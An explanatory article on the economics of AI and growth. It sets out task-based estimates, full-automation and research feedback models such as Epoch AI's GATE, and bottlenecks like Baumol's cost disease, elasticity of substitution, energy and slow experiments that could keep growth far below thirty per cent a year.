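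Countries that export office work could lose more. If the clerk works in a Philippine call centre for an American customer who switches to AI, the Philippines loses the full $100 of exports. The World Bank warns that AI threatens call-centre work and entry-level jobs in software, finance and business services, which have been a route into the middle class in many developing countries. For example, a country that earned 6 per cent of its output from such exports and lost half of them over a decade would grow about 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly. That would cancel nearly a third of a one-point gain from AI, unless the workers found equally productive jobs.

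### How much would have to arrive, and for how long?

If AI added two percentage points to growth every year for ten years, world output would end up 22 per cent higher than it would have been without AI, since 1.02¹⁰ is about 1.22. Measured at market exchange rates, world growth would need an extra 2.6 points to reach 5 per cent, which would leave output about 29 per cent higher after ten years.

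No earlier technology raised productivity as quickly as AI would have to for the world economy to grow by five per cent a year. If each boost lasted 12 years, as the World Bank assumes, Aghion and Bunel's yearly figures imply that electricity raised labour productivity in Europe by about 17 per cent in total, and that computers and the internet raised it in the US by about 10 per cent. Each figure is for a single rich region, and the gains from electricity came after decades of preparation. AI would have to raise productivity by more, in less time, on average across all countries.

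The task-based formula gives a similar impression. If capital grows as fast as output, a 22 per cent rise in output requires TFP to rise by about 14 per cent. The world would therefore need about twice the 6.8 per cent gain that seemed reasonable in the central case for the US, one of the countries best placed to use AI.

The economists Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek came closer to 5 per cent with a simpler calculation for the US, which Cunningham summarises. If AI makes people who work mainly with information 30 per cent more productive, and their work is 60 per cent of the economy, output rises by 18 per cent. They spread this over ten years and add another point a year for faster innovation, which raises annual growth by about 2.8 points. If the whole world got the same boost, growth would pass 5 per cent even at market exchange rates. But information work makes up a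 smaller part of poorer economies, and the calculation assumes that almost everyone who does such work in the US gets the full benefit within a decade.

A slow start makes an average of 5 per cent even harder to reach. If the IMF's forecasts for 2026 and 2027 are right, the world economy would have to grow by 5.4 per cent a year from 2028 to average 5 per cent, at PPP, over the ten years to 2035. If growth stayed at 3.1 per cent until the end of 2030, it would have to average 6.9 per cent over the last five years. Even a very strong boom that began in the early 2030s could therefore leave the decade's average well below 5 per cent.

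Keeping growth at 5 per cent after the first decade would take another gain of the same size. Output would have to be 49 per cent above the no-AI path after twenty years and 81 per cent above after thirty. Once firms had given AI the office work it does well, further gains would have to come from elsewhere.

The boom could last longer if AI spread slowly from rich countries to the rest of the world, but growth would be lower in each decade than if every country gained at once. If AI raised output by 30 per cent in the rich countries over one decade, and by 30 per cent everywhere else over the next, it would add about 1.6 percentage points a year to world growth in the first decade and about 1.1 in the second, measured at market exchange rates.

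Automating manual work could also help sustain growth. Most of the estimates so far cover work that people do with text, images or code, so robots that could build houses or harvest fruit would bring further gains. Robots would spread more slowly than software, because someone has to manufacture each one.

Both of these would eventually run out. Growth would rise permanently only if AI kept making research more productive. According to Fraser Jenkins, Britain's output per person grew by an average of 0.39 per cent a year in the six centuries before steam power became widespread, around 1800, and by 1.16 per cent a year afterwards. That rise of about 0.8 points includes the effect of every later invention, and he is wary of any forecast in which AI has a larger lasting effect. An extra two points of growth a year would be two and a half times as large, and would have to come mainly from AI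 systems doing much of the research that people do now.

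## Why would full automation lead to growth of thirty per cent a year?

The world can invest part of what it produces in more machines, buildings and software, but it can't add workers this way. One firm can hire workers away from another, but the world's workforce grows only as children grow up and start work. If machines could do every job, this limit would disappear, because factories could make more machines to do the work.

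The economy could then invest its extra output in more machine workers, which would raise output again. This feedback loop is the main argument for explosive growth, and the task-based estimates don't include it.

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives three reasons why AI could cause explosive growth. The supply of machine workers could grow fast, research could speed up once machines can do it, and output could surge if AI takes over most tasks within a few years. Erdil and Besiroglu were then at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI.

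### Why more machines are not enough today

Suppose a country doubled its machines and buildings but had the same number of workers. If capital earns a third of income, output would rise by only about 26 per cent (2 to the power of one-third is 1.26), because each worker would have twice as much equipment to look after. Doubling the equipment again would add another 26 per cent, at twice the cost.

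Extra investment therefore soon stops being worthwhile. Building many more factories would be pointless with nobody to work in them. Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest only replaces worn-out capital.

With full automation, a country that doubled its machines would also double its workforce, so output would double. Each further doubling of machines would double output again.

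### How fast can such an economy grow?

Each year an economy saves a fraction *s* of its output *Y* and adds it to its capital *K*. A fraction *δ* of the existing capital wears out. Capital therefore changes by *sY* − *δK* over the year, and dividing by *K* gives its growth rate. If output is proportional to capital, output grows at the same rate:

growth = *s* ÷ *v* − *δ*

Here *v* is the capital-output ratio, *K* ÷ *Y*. It is about 3 today, so it takes roughly three dollars' worth of capital to produce one dollar of output a year. If the economy saves 25 per cent of its output and 5 per cent of its capital wears out each year, it grows by 25 ÷ 3 − 5, or about 3 per cent a year.

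That is no faster than the world economy grows now. Full automation at today's capital-output ratio would let growth continue without new ideas or population growth, but would not speed it up. *Eureka all day long* cites a review of growth models in which Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek make a similar point. They find that if machines did all the work but technology did not improve, growth would settle at a constant rate that depended on the share of output saved.

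For growth of 30 per cent, the ratio of capital to output would have to fall to about 0.7, since 25 ÷ 0.7 − 5 is roughly 30. If people saved 40 per cent of output, as some East Asian countries have done, a ratio of about 1.1 would be enough. So growth this fast requires both machines that can do every job and a dollar's worth of capital that produces about three or four times as much as it does now.

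### Would cheap machine workers lower the ratio?

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the cost of a machine worker from the amount of computing the human brain does. Their central estimate is 10¹⁵ operations a second. Hardware that could match this cost about $15,000 at the time.

They then use a standard formula for output, with figures for the US economy:

output = *A* × *L*^0.7 × *K*^0.3

*L* is the number of workers, human or machine, *K* is other capital, and *A* is the level of technology, which stays fixed. Once money can buy both workers and equipment, an economy grows fastest by putting 70 per cent of its capital into machine workers and 30 per cent into everything else. The table applies the formula to several possible costs, assuming that 5 per cent of all capital wears out each year.

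| Cost of a machine worker | Capital-output ratio | Growth if 25% of output is saved | Growth if 40% is saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 0.3 | 77% | 126% |
| $15,000 | 0.7 | 33% | 56% |
| $50,000 | 1.5 | 11% | 21% |
| $150,000 | 3.3 | 3% | 7% |

The result depends heavily on the cost of an AI worker, which nobody knows. Plausible estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of ten thousand, far more than the range in the table. Chips also wear out or become obsolete within a few years. If all capital lost 30 per cent of its value each year, the economy would have to save 40 per cent of its output to grow by 30 per cent, even if each AI worker cost $15,000. But Erdil and Besiroglu note that the price of computing has been halving about every two and a half years. At that pace, an AI worker that costs $150,000 today would cost $15,000 in a little over eight years.

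A less obvious assumption in the formula, that an economy can make up for a shortage of equipment by adding more workers, matters just as much. In the figures Erdil and Besiroglu use, an American worker has about $390,000 of capital, including buildings. In their fast-growing economy, each $15,000 machine worker has only about $6,400 of other capital and still produces $32,000 a year. The assumption may be reasonable for software that writes reports, but a machine that lays bricks still needs scaffolding and a cement mixer.

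If every machine worker needed as much equipment as an American worker does now, the ratio would be about 3.6 and growth would be only 2 per cent a year. Cheap machine workers would reduce the total cost very little, because most of the money would go on equipment.

### What factories need in order to copy themselves

Binder avoids this assumption by starting from data on what industries use. The US government publishes input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and companion tables record how much equipment each industry has. Binder uses these to work out how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work and factories otherwise used the same methods as in 2017.

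He finds that physical output could double about once a year. The capital-output ratio falls for two reasons, even though no factory needs less equipment. The main reason is that the economy would make different things. Houses and shops use a lot of capital but do not help to make more machines. In the fastest-growing economy, machinery rises from 1 to 17 per cent of output, and construction from 5 to 20 per cent. The second reason is that factories could run day and night, so each machine would produce more in a year.

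The robots themselves are a small part of the cost. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour pays for itself in about six weeks. *The AI Industrial Explosion* sets out the full calculation and adds obstacles to it one at a time. The table shows the resulting annual growth rates.

| What the calculation includes | Factories run as they do now | Factories run day and night |
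|---|---|---|
| Free labour, all output reinvested | 84% | 134% |
| Cost of robots and computing | 75% | 120% |
| Costlier mining and energy | 67% | 101% |
| Delays in building and delivery | 57% | 80% |
| People consume part of the output | 26% | 38% |

In the last row, people consume roughly half of what the economy could otherwise reinvest, which leaves growth close to 30 per cent a year without technology improving beyond full automation. This is better evidence than the calculation from brain computing, because it does not assume that workers can manage with a sixtieth of today's equipment.

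Binder measures physical output and does not convert it to GDP, because machines would become so cheap that the result would depend mainly on which year's prices statisticians used. The economy would also take time to reach these growth rates, because it has very few robots today and too few of the machine tools needed to make them. Binder expects total production to take several years to double once AI can do all human work, and electricity generation to take about four. Even if such AI arrived in 2030, growth over the decade to 2036 would average much less than 30 per cent a year.

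Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate a similar speed in *The Industrial Explosion*, where they find that robot factories could copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology. They also describe an earlier stage, in which AI directs human workers who have not been trained for the job. They estimate that this could raise physical output to ten times today's level within a few years.

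### How new ideas could make growth accelerate

So far technology has stood still, and growth has been fast but steady. If machines could also do research, growth could keep getting faster.

Any number of people can use the same idea at once, which is not true of a machine. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* gives the example of the chain rule in calculus, which does not run out however many people use it, whereas each extra person in a building leaves less space for the others. An economy that doubled its workers and equipment could copy every factory and double its output without any new ideas. If some of the extra workers did research, output would more than double. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

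Research also gets harder as the easier discoveries run out. Erdil and Besiroglu describe both effects with two equations:

output = *A* × *K*^*β*

growth of *A* = constant × *I*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*φ*

*A* is the level of technology and *K* now stands for everything that output can buy, including machine workers. The exponent *β* measures how much output rises when *K* does. If *β* is 1, doubling *K* doubles output. *I* is spending on research, *λ* measures how much extra spending speeds up discovery, and *φ* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

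Technology can grow at a steady rate only if research spending grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of research. At that steady rate, technology grows *λ* ÷ *φ* times as fast as research spending. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated this ratio at about 0.32 for the US economy, so doubling research spending eventually raises the level of technology by about 25 per cent.

Now suppose that output, research spending and *K* all grow at the same rate, *g*. Better technology adds 0.32*g* to the growth of output, and the larger *K* adds *βg*. If these come to more than *g*, growth cannot stay at *g* and has to speed up. The condition for acceleration is therefore:

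*β* + 0.32 > 1, or *β* > 0.68

Today people can use output to add machines and buildings but not workers, so *β* is about one-third. The sum is 0.65, and growth would fade if the number of people stopped rising. With full automation, *β* would be close to 1. Even if a tenth of output depended on land and other things that people can't make more of, *β* would be 0.9, well above the threshold.

This is a semi-endogenous growth model, in which growth comes from research but lasts only as long as the research effort keeps growing. The model explains why growth in the richest countries has been steady for more than a century while the number of researchers has risen enormously. In one version that Erdil and Besiroglu set out, output without automation grows in the long run at only one and a half times the rate of population growth. Davidson considers stagnation this century highly plausible for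 the same reason.

However, growth can accelerate very slowly. In the economy from the first calculation, with full automation and a capital-output ratio of 3, growth starts at 4.3 per cent a year if technology is initially improving by 1 per cent a year. If *β* is 1, *λ* is 1 and research takes a constant share of output, growth rises to only about 5.4 per cent after ten years and takes more than fifty years to reach 30 per cent.

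If the ratio had already fallen to 0.7, growth would start above 30 per cent, and research spending would double in less than three years. Each doubling would eventually raise technology by 25 per cent. So over a single decade, explosive growth depends much more on how cheaply machines can make more machines than on how many new ideas they produce. Ideas matter more for how long the growth could last, though they could also speed up the production of machines by making robots and chips cheaper.

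### Has growth accelerated like this before?

Davidson's argument starts with a similar loop that ran for most of history. Better ways of growing food allowed more people to survive, and more people had more ideas, so world growth sped up.

The loop ended in about 1880, when people in the richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. More output no longer led to more people, and since about 1900 growth in the leading economies has been roughly constant. Davidson argues that AI could restore the loop, with extra output paying for more AI systems instead of feeding more people.

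His colleague David Roodman fitted a power law to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE. In this equation, the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. For example, if the first doubling of output takes 24 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 years, and so on. The total time approaches 48 years as the doublings continue, so output would become infinite at that point. Output in Roodman's equation becomes infinite in the same way, in 2047.

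The date means only that growth would keep speeding up until something outside the equation stopped it; nobody expects output to become infinite. The equation already fits badly, because actual growth is slower than it implies. If a power law reaches infinity in 2047, the economy should be growing by about 5 per cent a year or more by now, unless the growth rate rises more than in proportion to output.

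The early data are also disputed. Figures for ancient output are mostly rough estimates of population multiplied by a guess at income per person. The researcher Ben Garfinkel has argued that these figures cannot show whether growth sped up smoothly or in a few jumps, such as the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that the dispute is reasonable but think the model captures the main pattern.

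If growth rose in separate jumps, there is less reason to expect another jump just because the economy has become larger. But the argument from automation depends on whether machines can replace people and how much they cost to make, which we can study directly, rather than on ancient history. The historical record is mainly useful for showing that the growth rate has changed enormously before. Davidson gives more weight to the recent, steady growth when forecasting the near future, and more to the long acceleration when looking further ahead.

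### What if AI automates most tasks but not all?

Growth could also reach 30 per cent a year for a while without a self-sustaining loop. If AI took over most tasks within a few years, the one-off rise in output would be large and fast enough to look like a lasting shift to faster growth.

Suppose that AI makes most tasks almost free, and that people and equipment move to the fraction *f* that it cannot do. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, output is then multiplied by:

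(1 ÷ *f*)^(1 ÷ (1 − *σ*))

Here *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which must be below one for this formula to hold. If AI can do 90 per cent of tasks and the elasticity is 0.5, output rises a hundredfold. One factor of ten comes from putting ten times as many people and machines on each remaining task. The other comes from the huge supply of the automated tasks, which partly makes up for the scarcity of the rest.

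Growth would average 58 per cent a year if the hundredfold rise took ten years, but only 12 per cent if it took forty. The formula also assumes unlimited AI. If AI could add only nine times as much work as people and machines already do on each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the world's computing hardware at the time could have run at most 100 million machine workers. They consider this the weakest of their three mechanisms.

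### Epoch AI's GATE model

Epoch AI built a model of the whole process, which it describes in *GATE* (2025). The name stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous. The model has three linked parts:

- **AI development.** Spending on chips and research increases the amount of effective computing, which allows for better software as well as more hardware.
- **Automation.** Training AI systems with more computing lets them do more tasks. The rest of the computing runs "digital workers", which do those tasks alongside people.
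- **The economy.** Human and digital workers combine with other capital and natural resources to produce output. Part of the output then pays for more chips and research.

An imaginary planner divides output between consumption and investment to make people as well off as possible over time. Total factor productivity stays constant, so AI speeds up research on chips and software but not on medicines or materials. Growth comes almost entirely from having more workers.

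*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports results from two versions of the model. In the default version, growth can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks, and it passes 30 per cent a year when AI has automated 50 to 70 per cent.

The other version adds three obstacles. Investors expect to capture only part of the benefits of AI research, they think there is an even chance that automation will stop at 30 per cent of tasks, and workers who lose their jobs to AI never move to other tasks. With these obstacles, growth is 12 per cent a year when AI has automated 40 per cent of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

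GATE's default elasticity between tasks is about 0.6. By the formula above, making 30 per cent of tasks almost free would then multiply the total amount of work done by about 2.5. That is an increase of 20 per cent a year if it is spread over five years, but only 3 per cent a year over thirty. The fast growth in GATE therefore depends as much on how quickly automation happens as on how far it goes.

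Automation is fast in the model because the planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about 35 times what the five largest US technology companies may spend in 2026. The planner invests this much because AI could do the work that people are now paid to do, and Potlogea and Ho put the world's wage bill at about $50 trillion a year. In the default version, the world economy grows by 23 per cent in 2027, which they reject as extremely unlikely.

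The model also leaves out robots. In its announcement of *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI acknowledges that the model treats software as a perfect substitute for people in every task, including physical ones, and advises against reading the results as precise predictions. GATE is more useful for showing that growth could speed up well before full automation than for predicting when it will.

Slower automation gives lower growth in other models too. According to Cunningham, Korinek and Suh find that growth rises to about 18 per cent a year if AI takes twenty years to automate all work.

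### How likely did the authors think it was?

According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century at about 30 per cent, assuming that people develop sufficiently advanced AI. Assuming nearly complete automation, Erdil and Besiroglu themselves judged explosive growth about as likely as not, which they define as 33 to 66 per cent. They considered anything below 20 per cent unreasonably low. Epoch AI's summary of their work, *Explosive Growth from AI*, put the odds at "perhaps slightly better than even".

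All these figures cover the period to 2100 and depend on automation happening first, so the chance for the next ten years must be lower. GATE's lead author, Erdil, has said that he does not expect US growth to average 30 per cent a year over that decade, although the model produces such growth with some reasonable settings. He expects it to take longer and is unsure how far to trust the model, according to Cunningham. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, he and Besiroglu thought that AI able to do all human work was about three decades off.

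Potlogea and Ho became more confident that AI could greatly speed up growth, because the obstacles they added to GATE made less difference than they had expected. But they think it is a mistake to be nearly certain either way.

Two other Epoch AI researchers, Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman, discussed the question on its podcast in 2025. Edelman disagreed with GATE mainly about investment. In the model, investors bet on the distant future, whereas Edelman expects real investors to spend some multiple of what AI already earns. That would slow automation, but Edelman still thought that automating every job would bring growth of at least 30 per cent a year for five years or more.

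Sevilla expected much less growth from AI that could do only office and research work. Epoch AI had estimated that people in the US spend about 30 per cent of their working time on tasks they could do remotely. Sevilla thought that automating these tasks over a decade might raise growth to about 10 per cent a year, but that reaching 30 per cent would also require very large numbers of robots.

Since then, AI has advanced faster in research than in physical work. In August 2026 Binder wrote that AI had begun to find original proofs for long-open mathematical problems. His examples of manual tasks that robots could do were folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes.

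## What could hold growth far below thirty per cent?

Even if AI could do all research and office work, the economy would still need electricians, nurses and building inspectors. Nobody can expand this kind of work quickly, so it would limit output however cheap everything else became. Such bottlenecks are the main reason many economists expect much slower growth than models of full automation imply.

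### What happens if half of all work becomes free?

How much a bottleneck matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, *σ*. The standard formula for combining *n* equally important tasks is:

output = [(*y*₁^*r* + *y*₂^*r* + … + *y*ₙ^*r*) ÷ *n*]^(1 ÷ *r*), where *r* = (*σ* − 1) ÷ *σ*

Here *y*₁ is the amount of task 1 that people and machines do, *y*₂ the amount of task 2, and so on. With an elasticity above one, *r* is positive, and plenty of one task can make up for having none of another. If the elasticity is below one, *r* is negative and the economy produces nothing when any task is missing.

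With an elasticity of 0.5, *r* is −1. If half of all tasks are office work, half are manual, and the economy starts with one unit of each kind of work, output is 1 ÷ (0.5/1 + 0.5/1), or 1. If AI then supplies unlimited office work at no cost, the first term in the sum falls to zero and output doubles to 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2. If the office workers also move to manual jobs and do them as well as the people already there, the supply of manual work doubles and output rises to 1 ÷ (0.5/2), or 4.

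After that, better AI adds nothing to output, which grows only as fast as manual work does. Most of the gain comes early. If the office workers stay in office work, the first tenfold increase in office work raises output by 82 per cent, the second by 9 per cent, and the third by less than 1 per cent.

Bottlenecks limit the total gain in output, but they still allow very fast growth over a decade. Output that doubles in ten years grows by about 7 per cent a year, and output that quadruples grows by about 15 per cent.

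The next table shows the smallest share of today's work that AI must make free within ten years for growth to average a given rate. It assumes that output would otherwise grow by 3 per cent a year, and that workers and equipment move easily to the remaining tasks.

| Average growth over ten years | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 9% | 6% |
| 15% | 54% | 42% | 28% |
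| 30% | 80% | 69% | 50% |

If workers could not move at all, growth of 30 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5 would require AI to make 90 per cent of work free, rather than 69 per cent.

Epoch AI estimates that Americans spend about 30 per cent of their working time on tasks they could do remotely. If AI made 30 per cent of all tasks free in ten years, growth would average about 11 per cent a year at an elasticity of 0.5. That is close to Sevilla's guess of 10 per cent for the same change.

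### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol noticed that a string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes to play as it did in Beethoven's day. Musicians' pay has risen anyway, because they could otherwise leave for industries where productivity has grown. Concerts have therefore become more expensive relative to factory goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, or the Baumol effect.

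In the example above, manual work's share of all spending rises from half to 91 per cent after the first tenfold increase in office work, even though the amount of manual work does not increase.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Erdil and Besiroglu explain that, in this model, growth can stay modest even when machines do nearly everything. The model also allows explosive growth, for example if AI takes over all production and all research.

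The idea helps to explain why US income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870 while machines took over one task after another. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), but growth did not speed up. This is a good reason to doubt that any particular invention will transform growth. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that, but reply that AI able to replace workers, unlike electricity or the computer, would let an economy invest in more workers as it now invests in more machines.

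### Weak links in the US economy

*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), gives the most detailed estimate of how long bottlenecks could slow growth. They call these bottlenecks "weak links".

They first estimate the gain if AI did some work infinitely well and nothing else changed. Software is about 2 per cent of US output. At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, unlimited free software would make the US less than 1 per cent richer. If AI did all office and research work, which they put at a third of output, the gain would be about 19 per cent at an elasticity of 0.3 and 50 per cent at 0.5.

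These figures apply if everyone who used to do that work stays idle. If they all moved to the remaining jobs and were as productive as the people already there, while the total amount of machinery stayed the same, the same formula would give gains of 48 and 100 per cent. Spread over ten years, gains of 19 to 100 per cent would add between 2 and 7 percentage points to annual growth, so retraining matters about as much as the elasticity does.

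The full model follows the economy over time. Either a person or a machine can do each task, and firms switch to the machine as soon as it becomes cheaper. At that point the two cost the same, so the gain comes only afterwards, as machines improve faster than people. Some output funds research, which improves the machines further, and firms then automate more tasks, including research tasks.

To measure how fast machines have taken over tasks, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in several industries and estimate how many machines did in each decade. For US private business, the share rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023, which means machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. Combining this with productivity data, they infer that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points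 a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, total factor productivity in US business would have grown 87 per cent less since then.

In one of the model's two projections, automation continues as it has since 1950. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. The growth rates are for US income per person, so total output grows about one percentage point faster.

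| | Automation as in the past | Every industry like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start of the simulation | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth in 2030 | close to 2% | just over 6% |
| Growth in 2040 | a little over 2% | nearly 10% |
| Later | 2.5% by 2075 | infinite income before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

Growth is somewhat faster in a later version of the simulations, which Jones presented in May (*A.I. and Our Economic Future*, 2026). If every industry is like computers, growth in this version reaches 13 per cent by 2040 (Bayesian Investor, *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, 2026). If automation continues as in the past, output in 2040 is only 4 per cent higher than it would be at a constant growth rate (Coey, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, 2026).

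The fast scenario starts with a higher growth rate than the US actually had. Total US output grew by only 2.2 per cent in 2025, so if industries do start to improve like computers, they will start several years later than the model assumes. The model's figure for 2040 is therefore not a forecast for that year.

The slow scenario depends on ChatGPT's judgement about which tasks machines did in 1950. Jones and Tonetti, who describe their numbers as preliminary, report that if the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the estimated gap between machines and people falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1.

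In their slow scenario, growth over the next 75 years is practically the same whether people must always do 3 per cent of tasks or machines eventually do everything. Whether AI can ever do that last 3 per cent therefore has almost no bearing on growth to 2036.

The speed of automation matters far more. In the fast scenario, machines take over about 4 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, or a third of them in a decade. At an elasticity of 0.3, they would have to take over four-fifths in a decade for growth to reach 30 per cent. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, mainly because it believes automation will come sooner than Jones allows.

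### What is the elasticity?

Nobody has measured the elasticity between tasks for the whole economy. Economists have instead estimated how easily firms replace workers with capital. Jones and Tonetti cite a review that puts this elasticity at 0.3, and newer studies that put it between 0.4 and 0.7. Erdil and Besiroglu use another review, which gives a plausible range for the US of 0.45 to 0.87. They think the elasticity would have to be below about a third to prevent a massive rise in output. The 0.3 estimate is slightly below that threshold.

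Economists also disagree about which estimates apply to tasks. When machines become cheaper, a firm can use more of them for the tasks they already do, and it can also give them tasks that people used to do. Jones and Tonetti argue that the estimates for capital and labour pick up both changes, so the elasticity between tasks must be lower. This is a good argument, but it shows only that an elasticity of 0.3 is possible.

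Their other evidence is the share of US business income that goes to the owners of computers. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, although computing power has grown enormously. The formula predicts such a fall when the elasticity is below one, because the price of computing then falls faster than its use rises.

Computers' share of income has fallen surprisingly little. Suppose, for illustration, that computing grew a thousandfold relative to output over those years. With an elasticity of 0.3 and no new uses for computers, their share would have dropped to practically zero. Either people found new uses almost as fast as computing became cheap, or the elasticity is much higher (0.95 would fit the fall without any new uses). Jones and Tonetti's model can explain the small fall by new uses, since it lets machines take over more tasks.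 But then we can't tell from the low elasticity alone how much an abundant technology will add to output.

The choice also changes what their model predicts in the very long run. Growth eventually explodes if the feedback from automation to research and back is greater than one. They approximate it by:

feedback = [growth in people's own productivity + automation rate ÷ (1 − *σ*)] ÷ growth of output

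With automation as in the past, the feedback is (0.5 + 1.7 ÷ 0.7) ÷ 3, or just under one. Growth then settles at a finite rate, estimated at 19 per cent a year, but takes far more than a century to get there. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, the feedback is 1.3, and growth explodes. Even in the fast scenario, where the feedback is about 2, the explosion takes nearly forty years, so whether the feedback is above or below one is a poor guide to growth over the next ten years.

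A range of 0.3 to 0.7 seems reasonable, with the lower half more likely over a decade because firms need time to redesign their products around whatever has become cheap. The range may not hold when half of all tasks become free, since all the evidence comes from small changes in an economy where people still did a large part of the work.

### Can research outrun the bottlenecks?

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes a far faster path. Its model divides research into fields that help each other. Better software speeds up chip design, and better chips can run more AI researchers, who improve both software and chips. Higher output also pays for more research of every kind.

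Fields that help each other can accelerate even if none of them could do so alone. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in software eventually leads to a further 0.8 per cent in software and 0.3 per cent in chips, and a 1 per cent improvement in chips leads to a further 0.8 per cent in chips and 0.3 per cent in software. In either field alone, each round of improvement would be smaller than the last, and progress would slow almost to nothing. But if both improve by 1 per cent, the next round improves each by 1.1 per cent, and later rounds are larger still. In the model of Davidson and colleagues, growth explodes when all this feedback, including the extra money for research, outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

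They also ran a simple simulation, based on recent trends in AI, in which AI does all the research on software but only 5 per cent of the research in other fields. Within six years the model reaches a singularity, the point at which its equations give infinite values. If AI takes over tasks fast enough, bottlenecks do not prevent this.

By the formula for free tasks, output can grow by 30 per cent a year if AI takes over a large enough share of the remaining human tasks every year, about 12 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5 or 17 per cent at an elasticity of 0.3. Both rates are several times the pace in Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario. The two models do not contradict each other, because Jones and Tonetti's extends the pace at which machines have taken over work in the past, while the free-task formula shows what would happen if that pace no longer applied.

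The simulation's six years begin only when AI does all software research. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have said they plan to have their models develop the next ones, but it is uncertain when that will happen. Rapid progress in AI also does not immediately produce rapid growth in output. *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, by the research group Forethought, gives separate odds for three feedback loops: about 50 per cent that better software alone could keep AI progress accelerating, 65 per cent for better chip technology, and 80 per cent for producing more chips. Producing more chips has the best odds but requires factories, which take the longest to build.

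### Energy, minerals and building time

Growth must eventually stop because the Earth is finite, but the limits are a long way off. According to the figures Erdil and Besiroglu use, sunlight brings the Earth about a thousand times as much energy as people consume, and built-up land covers about 1.5 per cent of the habitable area. At a growth rate of 30 per cent a year, output would take about 18 years to grow a hundredfold and 26 years to grow a thousandfold.

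That answers the objection about ultimate limits but understates how hard the change would be. If land use rose in proportion to output during ten years of 30 per cent growth, built-up areas would cover about a fifth of all habitable land. The economy would have to use land much more efficiently, or people would have to accept a far more built-up landscape.

The time it takes to build mines, power stations and grids is a stronger objection. Binder's calculations in the previous section include this time and still give growth of 26 to 38 per cent a year, but only once the robots exist and can do every job. If electricity generation doubled only every four years, as he expects at first, and the economy needed electricity in proportion to its output, growth could not exceed 19 per cent a year. At that rate, output would still be more than five times as large after a decade.

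Erdil and Besiroglu point to China, which grew by about 15 per cent in its best years, so growth of 30 per cent would be only about twice the fastest pace a large country has managed. But China was catching up with richer countries, which the world as a whole cannot do.

They also roughly estimate the chance that some unexpected shortage will appear. Since the spread of farming, growth has sped up about thirtyfold and one new limit has appeared, slowing population growth. From this, a standard rule for estimating odds from very few events gives a 40 per cent chance of another limit before growth speeds up tenfold. They think the true chance is much lower, because growth needs only about two-thirds of the economy's inputs to expand along with output. The calculation relies on a single event, so neither estimate is very reliable.

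### Slow experiments and harder ideas

Slow experiments could limit how much AI speeds up research. AI can read a thousand papers while a cell culture grows, but if a fifth of the time in a typical research project goes on experiments that nobody can hurry, research can become at most five times as fast, even if AI does all the thinking instantly. Adding more AI researchers does not help with steps that have to happen one after another. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* examines this limit.

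If research became five times faster and raised growth in total factor productivity worldwide from 0.8 to 4 per cent a year, output growth would still rise to roughly 8 per cent once investment had caught up. It would then tend to fade as ideas became harder to find.

Benjamin Jones has made a broader version of this argument. As Bazzichi and colleagues summarise his work, if some steps of research are hard to speed up, they limit how much AI can add to the supply of ideas. In the paper behind his slides, Jones gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix (a standard calculation on a table of numbers) very quickly, while a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting. The economist Matt Clancy made a similar argument against Besiroglu in the Asterisk debate, doubting that AI would remove every step that needs people or the physical world.

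That example is quickly becoming outdated, because AI systems now choose and carry out long pieces of mathematical research. The point about experiments holds up much better. A clinical trial that follows patients for five years takes five years whether a person or an AI designed it, although better simulations could make some trials unnecessary.

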